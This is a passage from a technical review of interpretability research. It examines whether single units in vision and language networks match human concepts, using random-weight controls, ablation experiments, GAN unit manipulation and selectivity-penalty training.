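In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for better directions without using labels. They recorded the activations of 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object. They then used the K-means algorithm to group images with similar activations, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most, as measured by another image network.

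The K-means directions averaged −0.0159 on this index, where higher is better and the units are arbitrary. The best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, and single neurons scored lower than both. Klindt and colleagues also split the neurons into the 128 highest-scoring and the 128 lowest-scoring, and ran K-means on each half. The two sets of directions scored about equally well, so neurons that look meaningless individually can apparently still form meaningful patterns together.

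K-means has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it looks for groups of images that the network represents similarly, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images are similar. The index also has limited support from human data. Klindt and colleagues used the same similarity measure to imitate people choosing which of two images would strongly activate a neuron. It matched people's answers with an AUC of up to 0.71 in early layers, but did worse in later ones. Those answers all concerned single neurons, but Colin and colleagues later tested people on learned features as well.

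What advantage the single neurons have over random directions may come from the activation function, which sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately. Klindt and colleagues argue that a neuron that is often the only one active for an image has to represent such images by itself, which should make it easier to interpret. Consistent with this, neurons whose activity closely followed that of the rest of the layer had lower scores.

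### What do untrained networks score?

Klindt and colleagues then repeated their analysis on a network with its initial random weights. The K-means directions already beat single neurons there, so their advantage is not evidence of anything the network learned. In the untrained network, colour was a good guide to which images would activate a direction. Training made the class of object a better guide than it had been.

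Network Dissection's count of detectors is more sensitive to training. In Bau and colleagues' charts, an AlexNet with random weights ranks below every trained network, although they do not give its count in the text. They also counted detectors at many points while an AlexNet learned to recognise scenes. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly 2.6 million images. The architecture and the probing dataset stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain why these detectors appeared. Colour detectors are presumably weaker evidence of learning, because a filter with random weights can easily favour one colour.

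The control was less reassuring for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions with fuzzing, which tests whether marked words in a passage fit a description. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, both for the descriptions and for how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activity. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

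Another control did score near chance. A token such as "Paris" normally enters the network as the same list of numbers, called its embedding, each time it occurs. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers at every occurrence.

The contrast suggests how the text alone could produce good scores. In a random network, "Paris" still has a fixed embedding, and random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a direction active on "Paris" and almost nowhere else. The description "the word Paris" then predicts very well when the feature is active, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris.

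Heap and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few features are active to the same degree and an autoencoder may be able to find them again. The nonlinear steps in real layers may add to the effect. In toy experiments, a small random network made even unstructured random inputs easier to describe with a few active features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

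Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is low if the feature is active on only one or two different tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the random ones. The fuzzing score does not distinguish a feature for one word from a feature for an abstract idea, because both can have accurate descriptions.

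Heap and colleagues mention two earlier results in which trained and random models did differ. In a single-layer transformer, automated interpretability scores separated trained from random weights, and on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

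### Replies and later controls

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features an autoencoder found in a randomly initialised GPT-2 also scored high on a test where a language model predicts which passages activate a feature. But these features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point. The paper proposes also checking whether features reappear after retraining.

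Random weights made a much bigger difference in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a transformer's own dimensions and does not train an autoencoder. The scores are AUCs:

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights | Features scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
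| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A search without predefined features found only one feature across the three random models. It was active on words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", which have no obvious connection. Random networks preserve the identity of each token, which is enough for a feature about a single word. Grouping different words by meaning probably requires training, which may be why this control worked better than the one in Heap and colleagues' study.

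The reverse control keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Descriptions of these features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for features from a fully trained autoencoder.

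That version is less random than it sounds, because training can change a direction a great deal while keeping it "near" its starting point. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any direction chosen in advance. Moving it until its similarity to its starting point falls to the 0.8 limit can raise that 0.02 to about 0.6.

An autoencoder with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single best feature predicted a concept such as sentiment, the two tied at 70% accuracy in one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

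A trained network can score about the same as an untrained one even when training has changed what it can do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that builds molecules step by step, and trained linear predictors to read properties of 32,054 molecules from the network's activity. For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and an untrained copy scored 0.581. But only the trained network can generate good molecules that chemists could make, so the test failed to detect what the network had learned.

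### Which comparisons should a score come with?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating a network with random weights as a formal null hypothesis. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to random copies, and count how often a random copy scores at least as high. One copy is not enough for this. If the trained network beats all of 19 random copies, the probability of such a result under the null hypothesis is 1 in 20. The paper calls passing this kind of test a low bar, and the results above suggest that different comparisons are needed for different claims:

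| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Random rotations of the same layer | Whether single units match concepts better than typical directions do |
| The best learned mixture of units, tested on new images | How much of the concept a single unit misses |
| The same architecture with random weights | Whether the score depends on what the network learned |
| An autoencoder with random parts | Whether training the autoencoder improved its features |

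*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds to Heap and colleagues' criticism with a more specific control for experiments that change a group of features. It compares the concept-matching group with a random group of the same size, spread over the same layers. If changing the concept-matching group affects the output more, the number of features and their layers cannot explain the difference.

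In all of these comparisons, the random version needs the same label search as the real one. Network Dissection gives each unit the best-scoring of more than a thousand labels, and with that many to choose from, some random units will score fairly well. If researchers gave each random unit a single label chosen in advance, the trained units would look better than they are.

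## Does the network rely on the units that match concepts?

Freiesleben gives two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the unit must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. IoU relates only to the first condition. Researchers test the second by fixing the unit's value, usually at zero, and measuring how the output changes.

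Removing one unit rarely lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, but it can halve the accuracy for a single class. Removing 20 well-chosen units can leave the network almost unable to recognise a class.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether units with a clear preference for one class matter more than other units. They measured the preference with an index based on one from neuroscience:

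class selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average over all the other classes. For a convolutional channel, the activation is the average over the whole map. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 0.9 on trucks and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

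Unlike IoU, class selectivity uses the network's own output classes and ignores where in the image the unit is active. It also depends on the number of classes. Suppose a wheel unit responds equally to 50 vehicle classes out of ImageNet's 1,000 and to no others. Then r is about 0.05 times m, so the selectivity is 0.91, although the unit prefers no single class. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to five and to no others has a selectivity of only 0.38.

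Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and recorded how much the error on test images rose. They compared this rise with each unit's selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, so removing more selective units raised the error barely more than removing others. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

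Very selective units look unimportant by this standard because they respond to few images. Activations in these layers are never negative, so a unit with a selectivity of 1 is exactly zero on every image outside its class, and setting it to zero changes nothing for those images. If a collection has 365 equally common classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then fails on every image of that class. Real units are seldom perfectly selective, but removing one can still affect only the images it responds to.

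Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance. Experiments that train networks to be more or less selective could test whether they do. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for classes, as they pointed out, so their result doesn't directly show whether units with a high IoU matter.

### Losses in single classes

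In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and recorded the accuracy for each class. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points for the class "waterfall", and also lowered it for "fountain" and "hot spring".

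The small loss in overall accuracy and the large losses on single classes are the same result measured in two ways. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so a fall of 0.2 points means the classes together lost about 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. In this layer, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

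The result for the worst-hit class can mislead, because some class will always do badly by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome for 10% of the images in each class, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. With 200 test images per class, as in the scene data, accuracy would typically move by about 2 percentage points in a class, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose nearly 7. Chance cannot plausibly explain a loss of 50 points, but a loss of 10 is less convincing evidence that the network relies on the unit.

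As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer, as in the earlier test of random directions, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when single units were removed. Removing a random direction is just as likely to hurt some class by chance, so chance is unlikely to fully explain the losses from removing single units.

The same experiments give the most direct evidence on IoU. Units with a higher IoU tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in the worst-hit class but a smaller loss in overall accuracy. Class selectivity predicted the loss in the worst-hit class better than IoU did. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both kinds of loss, although it contains no information about concepts.

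Researchers disagree about how strong these relationships are. Zhou and colleagues call the one between selectivity and the worst-hit class particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. "Relatively weak" seems the better description, since a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking explains about 5% of the variation in the other. IoU did worse than selectivity, so it would be only a little help in finding the units that matter most to some class.

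Knowing *which* concepts a unit matches was more informative. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts, which scene class removing the unit would hurt most. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. Its predictions were right for 38.67% of the units, compared with 0.27% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Predictions from class selectivity were right for 38.08%, and those from the correlation between the unit and each class for 38.28%.

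Zhou and colleagues note that concept scores did best of the three measures, but the lead amounts to two or three units out of the 512 that the two test networks have in this layer combined. Concept scores also did as well as measures based on the output classes themselves, which is more interesting. The match between a unit and "bed" is therefore some evidence of what the network uses the unit for.

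### Removing several units at once

For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt the class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 on the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize a class. For "ski resort", the top four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

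| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The accuracy for "ski resort" gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing a class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, so they did not simply pick units whose removal happened to lower accuracy on the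 test images.

Accuracy over all classes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, which adds up to about 255 percentage points across the 365 classes. "Ski resort" can account for at most 100 of those, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. That makes sense because the units respond to snow and trees, which also appear in other scenes.

This experiment starts from the important units and then looks up their labels. It shows that a class often depends on units with sensible labels, but a unit with a good label could still be unimportant. Bau and colleagues came closer to testing whether well-labeled units matter when they counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important units. Units important to many classes had a higher IoU than units important to one class or none.

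This result seems to conflict with the finding in AlexNet that removing units with a higher IoU reduces overall accuracy less, because removing a unit that matters to many classes should reduce it more. The two studies used different networks, concept lists and measures of accuracy, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflict.

Images altered to fool the network provide another kind of evidence. Bau and colleagues altered an image of a ski resort, with changes too small to see, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where there were no such objects. Over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were the ones that removal tests had shown to be important to the original class or the false one, although the algorithm that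 altered the images was not given this information.

### Why one removal can have no effect

A network can be redundant, meaning that a second unit covers for the first. Suppose that two airplane detectors have activations a₁ and a₂, both equal to 1 when an airplane is present, and that a later unit computes

b = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 0.5)

The value of b is 1.5 with both detectors, 0.5 with only one, and 0 with neither. If the network answers "runway" whenever b is positive, removing either detector alone changes no answers, but removing both changes all of them. Someone who tested the detectors one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

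Some training methods encourage networks to store information redundantly. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information from one direction to several others. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on whole channels of its last convolutional layer. Removing single units from that layer then did much less damage to the classes most affected, and fewer of the layer's units matched concepts.

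Redundancy may not explain every small loss. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) measures how independent a unit's representation is from the rest of its layer. It reports that class-selective units are quite independent but still not critical to the network's performance on new images. If the rest of the layer doesn't have a unit's information, it can't make up for the unit's removal. But this result doesn't show that such units are unimportant to their own classes, because a very selective unit can have little effect on overall performance for the arithmetical reason above.

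The damage from removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Later layers normally receive zero from a unit that is usually inactive, but a constant medium value has the same effect as a little of the concept being present in every image. Losses from studies that used different replacement values are therefore not directly comparable.

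### Making objects disappear from generated images

Image generators allow a more direct test, because the concept itself can appear in the output or vanish from it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the generated image, and the researchers compare each outline with the activation maps of the units. They then force a set of units on or off and measure

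causal effect = average area of the object with the units on − average area with the units off

They divide the result by the object's usual area, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

An image generator computes a unit's activity before it produces the image, so a unit whose activity matches trees cannot be detecting them in the image. The unit may not produce the trees either. For instance, a unit that produces the grass under trees might be active in an area that overlaps with the trees' outlines.

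The 2020 study has the clearest test of IoU, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by IoU alone. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", about 4% of the 512 units in the layer. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Selecting units by IoU can miss some of the units that produce a concept. In a GAN that generates kitchens, a unit that matches parts of windows was inactive in some images with large windows, so other units must also be able to produce windows. For this reason, *GAN Dissection* also uses optimisation to search for the set of units with the largest causal effect, regardless of their IoU.

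Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms by switching off 20 units chosen for their causal effect. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others, such as chairs in a conference room, are not. Another possibility is that switching off 20 units leaves enough others to draw the object. In a GAN for dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or their parts, and in a GAN for living rooms, 65 matched sofas.

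People can also find influential units without any concept masks. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and picked 20 units whose images had visible flaws. With these units switched off, people preferred the new images to the originals in 72.4% of judgments. With 20 random units switched off, the figure was 49.9%, close to the 50% expected if the change made no difference.

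### Do small losses count against representation?

Freiesleben takes the results of Zhou and colleagues as evidence that units do not represent concepts. Removing a unit reduces performance on a class by around 8% on average and 50% in one extreme case, which Freiesleben finds unconvincing as evidence that units do represent concepts. Freiesleben also infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

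The argument counts against the idea that one unit alone carries a concept, since the removal experiments found few units that were close to indispensable for any class. But the second condition also covers a unit whose removal only *changes* what the concept does, and Freiesleben grants that representation is usually only approximate. A loss of 15 points on bedrooms is such a change, so by this definition the bed unit represents beds to some degree.

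The inference about all 37 units is much weaker. Redundancy would produce small losses from single units, so these losses are weak evidence of what happens when the whole group is removed. If 37 losses of 8% added up, nothing would be left. In practice the losses overlap, but removing ten units still lowered accuracy on a class by more than 40 points in AlexNet, and removing 20 brought a class close to chance in VGG-16.

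Those units were chosen because removing them does damage, so removing a group chosen by IoU might do less. The church generator is the best evidence that a group chosen by IoU can matter a great deal, but the result may not hold for classifiers. Freiesleben considers generative models more promising in this respect and praises *GAN Dissection* for manipulating units.

Freiesleben did not test the prediction about airplanes, but doing so would be straightforward. Researchers would remove all 37 matching units from ResNet, measure the drop in accuracy for scenes such as runways and hangars, and compare it with the drop after removing 37 other units that are about equally active. If accuracy fell only slightly, redundancy among the matching units could not explain it, because none would be left. The network would have to get its information about airplanes from units that do not match "airplane",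 and IoU would be a poor guide to how it recognises airplanes.

### Concept-selective neurons in language models

Removal experiments on language models have also found specific but often small effects. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks for neurons that distinguish two meanings of a word, such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the predicted next words three to five times as much as removing a matched group of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The changes were tiny in absolute terms, partly because each removal involved about 50 neurons out of thousands.

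In GPT-2, removing the neurons for one meaning of a word made the model worse at predicting sentences that used that meaning. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose by 0.55 on those sentences and fell by 0.10 on sentences that used the word's other meaning. Removing neurons that did not distinguish the two meanings had little effect on either set of sentences.

Removing features can affect a model without changing its accuracy much. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies name-selective sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 on a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names. The model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, averaged 3.71. Removing one feature reduced this preference by 0.67 on prompts where that feature's name was correct, and had practically no effect on other prompts. With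 15 features removed, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts, because its answer changes only when the preference falls below zero.

The paper concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. The results fit that conclusion, but it may understate the features' combined effect. Each feature is selective for a particular name, so if the 15 features cover many different names, removing them took away only one or two relevant features for most prompts.

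*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds much larger effects from removing small groups of neurons, mostly confined to one kind of task. Removing neurons selected on one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, averaged over six models. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. The neurons were selected by their estimated contribution to the model's answers, not by how well their activity matched a concept, so the result doesn't show that a concept score would find them.

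In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) selected neurons by a concept score. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion. A neuron scored high for a trait if the statements about that trait activated it more than the others did. The researchers then raised the activations of the 30% of neurons that scored highest for one trait and lowered the activations of the neurons for the statement's real trait.

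Changing the neurons made a linear classifier that read the trait from one layer's activity switch to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model itself named the intended trait in at most about 50% of cases, and it often switched to a third trait instead. Changing neurons in only one layer had almost no effect on the model's answer.

So changing what a classifier can detect in a layer is much easier than changing what the model does. Even the success in changing the model's answers is modest for an intervention on nearly a third of the neurons. Each trait also had only 12 statements, and some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons will rank 12 statements fairly well by chance. Forcing a random 30% of the neurons to equally extreme values would show how much of the effect depends on the concept score.

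### Attention heads

Other studies from 2026 compare a concept score with causal effect for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from other tokens. A head outputs a list of numbers for each token, so it is not a unit in the sense used here, and Oikarinen and colleagues exclude heads from their framework. Computing IoU for a head requires first reducing its output to one value.

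Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, therefore used a score based on similarity. They wrote 1,050 prompts that illustrate seven relations between words, such as "opposite" and "plural", in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. A head gets a high concept score if its outputs are more alike for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, whatever the format.

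To measure causal effect, they gave the model prompts with scrambled examples, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and recorded how much the probability of the right answer, "Dirty", increased. Finally, they compared the heads at the top of the two rankings:

| Model | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s |
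|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, only six of the 100 heads that best represent a relation are also among the 100 that do most to restore the answer. Two random lists of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two, so the two properties are still somewhat related.

Heads with high concept scores can also influence the output. Opiełka and colleagues added the heads' typical outputs for "opposite" to the model's activity while it was about to translate "salty" into French. Outputs taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. Using the causally ranked heads instead mainly made the model produce an opening bracket, as if it were answering a multiple-choice question. When the prompt formats matched, the causally ranked heads had the stronger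 effect.

A head can help restore an answer without being needed for it, so removing heads could give a different result. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models that had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They removed the heads in order of either causal score or concept score, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for the causal ranking and 20.7 for the concept ranking. Removal by concept score reduced accuracy more than random removal in all 17 models, so the score helps find heads the model needs, though much less well than a direct measure of causal effect.

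Llama 3.1 70B also shows redundancy. Removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy. Pinier and colleagues caution that a small loss in accuracy may mean that other heads do overlapping work.

They also found many heads with an attention pattern that is easy to describe. These heads attend to the item that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%.

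## Does a network need selective units at all?

A removal experiment starts with a trained network, whose later layers have adapted to the units in earlier layers. Even if that network relies on its waterfall unit, another might have learned to recognise waterfalls without one. To find out whether a network has to develop selective units, researchers need to change how it is trained.

### Training with a selectivity penalty

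Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added class selectivity to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of a classifier's error, and it grows as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. Mean selectivity is the index (m − r) / (m + r) averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so each layer counts equally. A negative α makes selective units raise the loss, so training suppresses them, while a positive α encourages them. The output layer is exempt because each of its units has to respond to one class.

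The main experiment trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20 random starting points for each α:

| α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
| 5 | – | about 25% |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the average of the others, while a unit at 0.12 responds only 1.3 times as strongly. Suppressing some of this network's selectivity raised accuracy by two percentage points, so ordinary training had given it more than it needed. Accuracy began to fall once the mean index dropped to about 0.10.

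On CIFAR-10, suppressing selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. Selectivity in a ResNet20 could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about one percentage point when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of ten.

A network could lower the penalty by spreading each class over several units, which would leave a selective direction in the layer but no selective unit. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for its most class-selective directions. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. In the last two, the best directions stayed about as selective as before. The result is therefore less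 conclusive for layers like these, where most of the removal experiments on object units were done.

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of the selectivity that networks develop on their own, because the reward applies to every layer, including early ones whose units respond to edges and colours that many classes share. Forcing such a unit to prefer one class probably destroys information that the other classes need.

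Selectivity also has some benefits. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested similar networks on altered images. Suppressing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on images with natural kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, from 13.5% to 17%, and it helped with all 15 kinds. But the less selective networks did worse on adversarial images, which an algorithm alters to cause errors. Conversely, training on adversarial images made units more selective, and a training method that protects against natural damage made them less so.

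### Selectivity in the first epoch

If networks can do without most of their class selectivity, it is odd that they develop it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs it fell again in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

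The researchers then applied a strong penalty, with α = −20, to the early and middle layers at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, for all 60 epochs | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery |
| From any point between epoch 1 and epoch 5 onward | Almost the same accuracy as ordinary training |
| Only during the first four epochs | Lower accuracy at first, full recovery by epoch 20 |

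Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units offer a crude shortcut at the start of training, when early and late layers represent images in similar ways. The late layers can then use class information from the early ones almost directly. On this account, the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from that stage.

This qualifies the first result but doesn't overturn it. With α = −1, the setting that worked best for ResNet18, penalizing selectivity from the start also made little difference to ResNet-50. The recovery also shows that a network can miss the early peak in selectivity and still learn well if the penalty then stops.

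It is also unclear whether the missing selectivity caused the damage. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9, while a mean selectivity of 0.5 adds 10 to the loss when α is −20. Such a penalty could disrupt an untrained network by outweighing the task, whereas a network that already has useful features might withstand it. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property of the units from the start of training would help separate the two explanations.

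### Intuition and testable claims

A third paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), argues more broadly that researchers have too often relied on the intuitive appeal of single units instead of making claims that an experiment could refute. A striking picture of what activates a unit encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of what activates it, that the unit handles a definite part of the task, and that the rest of the network works in the same way.

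Even the first assumption can fail. If a neuron responds to random static, a method that searches for its single best image may return a plain grey square, because grey is the midpoint of the random variation. The images that activate the neuron most look nothing like that square.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is untestable because nobody can say what would count against it. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, since some may exist by chance or for reasons unrelated to the task. A strong version is a prediction about particular units and images. If a network needs individual curve-selective units, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. If it relies more on curve information spread across units, removing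 a curve-selective direction should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

Removal is a good test of what a finished network uses. But the hypothesis is that selectivity is "necessary to maximize test accuracy", and by Leavitt and Morcos's own argument, removal cannot show that a network had to develop selective units. Testing that would require penalizing selectivity for curves during training.

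Some work on concept scores already meets their standard. They praise *GAN Dissection* for testing how units affect the generated images, and the rotation test in *Network Dissection* could also have given a negative result. The criticism applies most clearly to people who treat a good match as evidence that the unit matters.

### Needed, used and correctly described

One reply to the training experiments is that class selectivity differs from concept alignment. For example, a unit that detects wheels may not prefer any one class. A unit can also prefer one class without matching anything that people have a word for.

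The reply is only partly convincing, because the two are still related. A wheel unit that responds equally to 20 of the 200 classes and not to the rest has a class selectivity of 0.83, so the penalty would discourage it. When the mean index is 0.12, at most about one unit in seven can be this selective, even if all the others have an index of zero. A unit for grass or stripes, which appear in many classes, could survive much more easily. Running Network Dissection on the penalised networks would show how many concept detectors remain.

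*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) reports a change in how a network works that class selectivity did not reflect. The researchers arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and trained neighbouring units to have similar weights. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%, and a measure of class selectivity barely moved, from 0.234 to 0.236. But the 16 units that a class activated most became more influential. Replacing their activations with those from another image changed the output 2.8 times as much as replacing those of 16 random units, up from 1.7 times with ordinary training. The researchers also concede that classes may be too coarse to reveal units for textures and parts.

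A second reply is that a particular network can rely on selective units even if networks in general don't need them. The scene-trained VGG-16 relies on units for things like snow and mountains to recognise ski resorts. A VGG-16 trained with a selectivity penalty might recognise them in some other way, but that would not change how the first one does it. Anyone who wants to explain or repair a particular network has to study the units it has.

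This reply still needs evidence for each layer. Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most class-selective units from the fully trained ResNet-50 did more damage than removing random ones in the last group of layers, but less in the early and middle layers.

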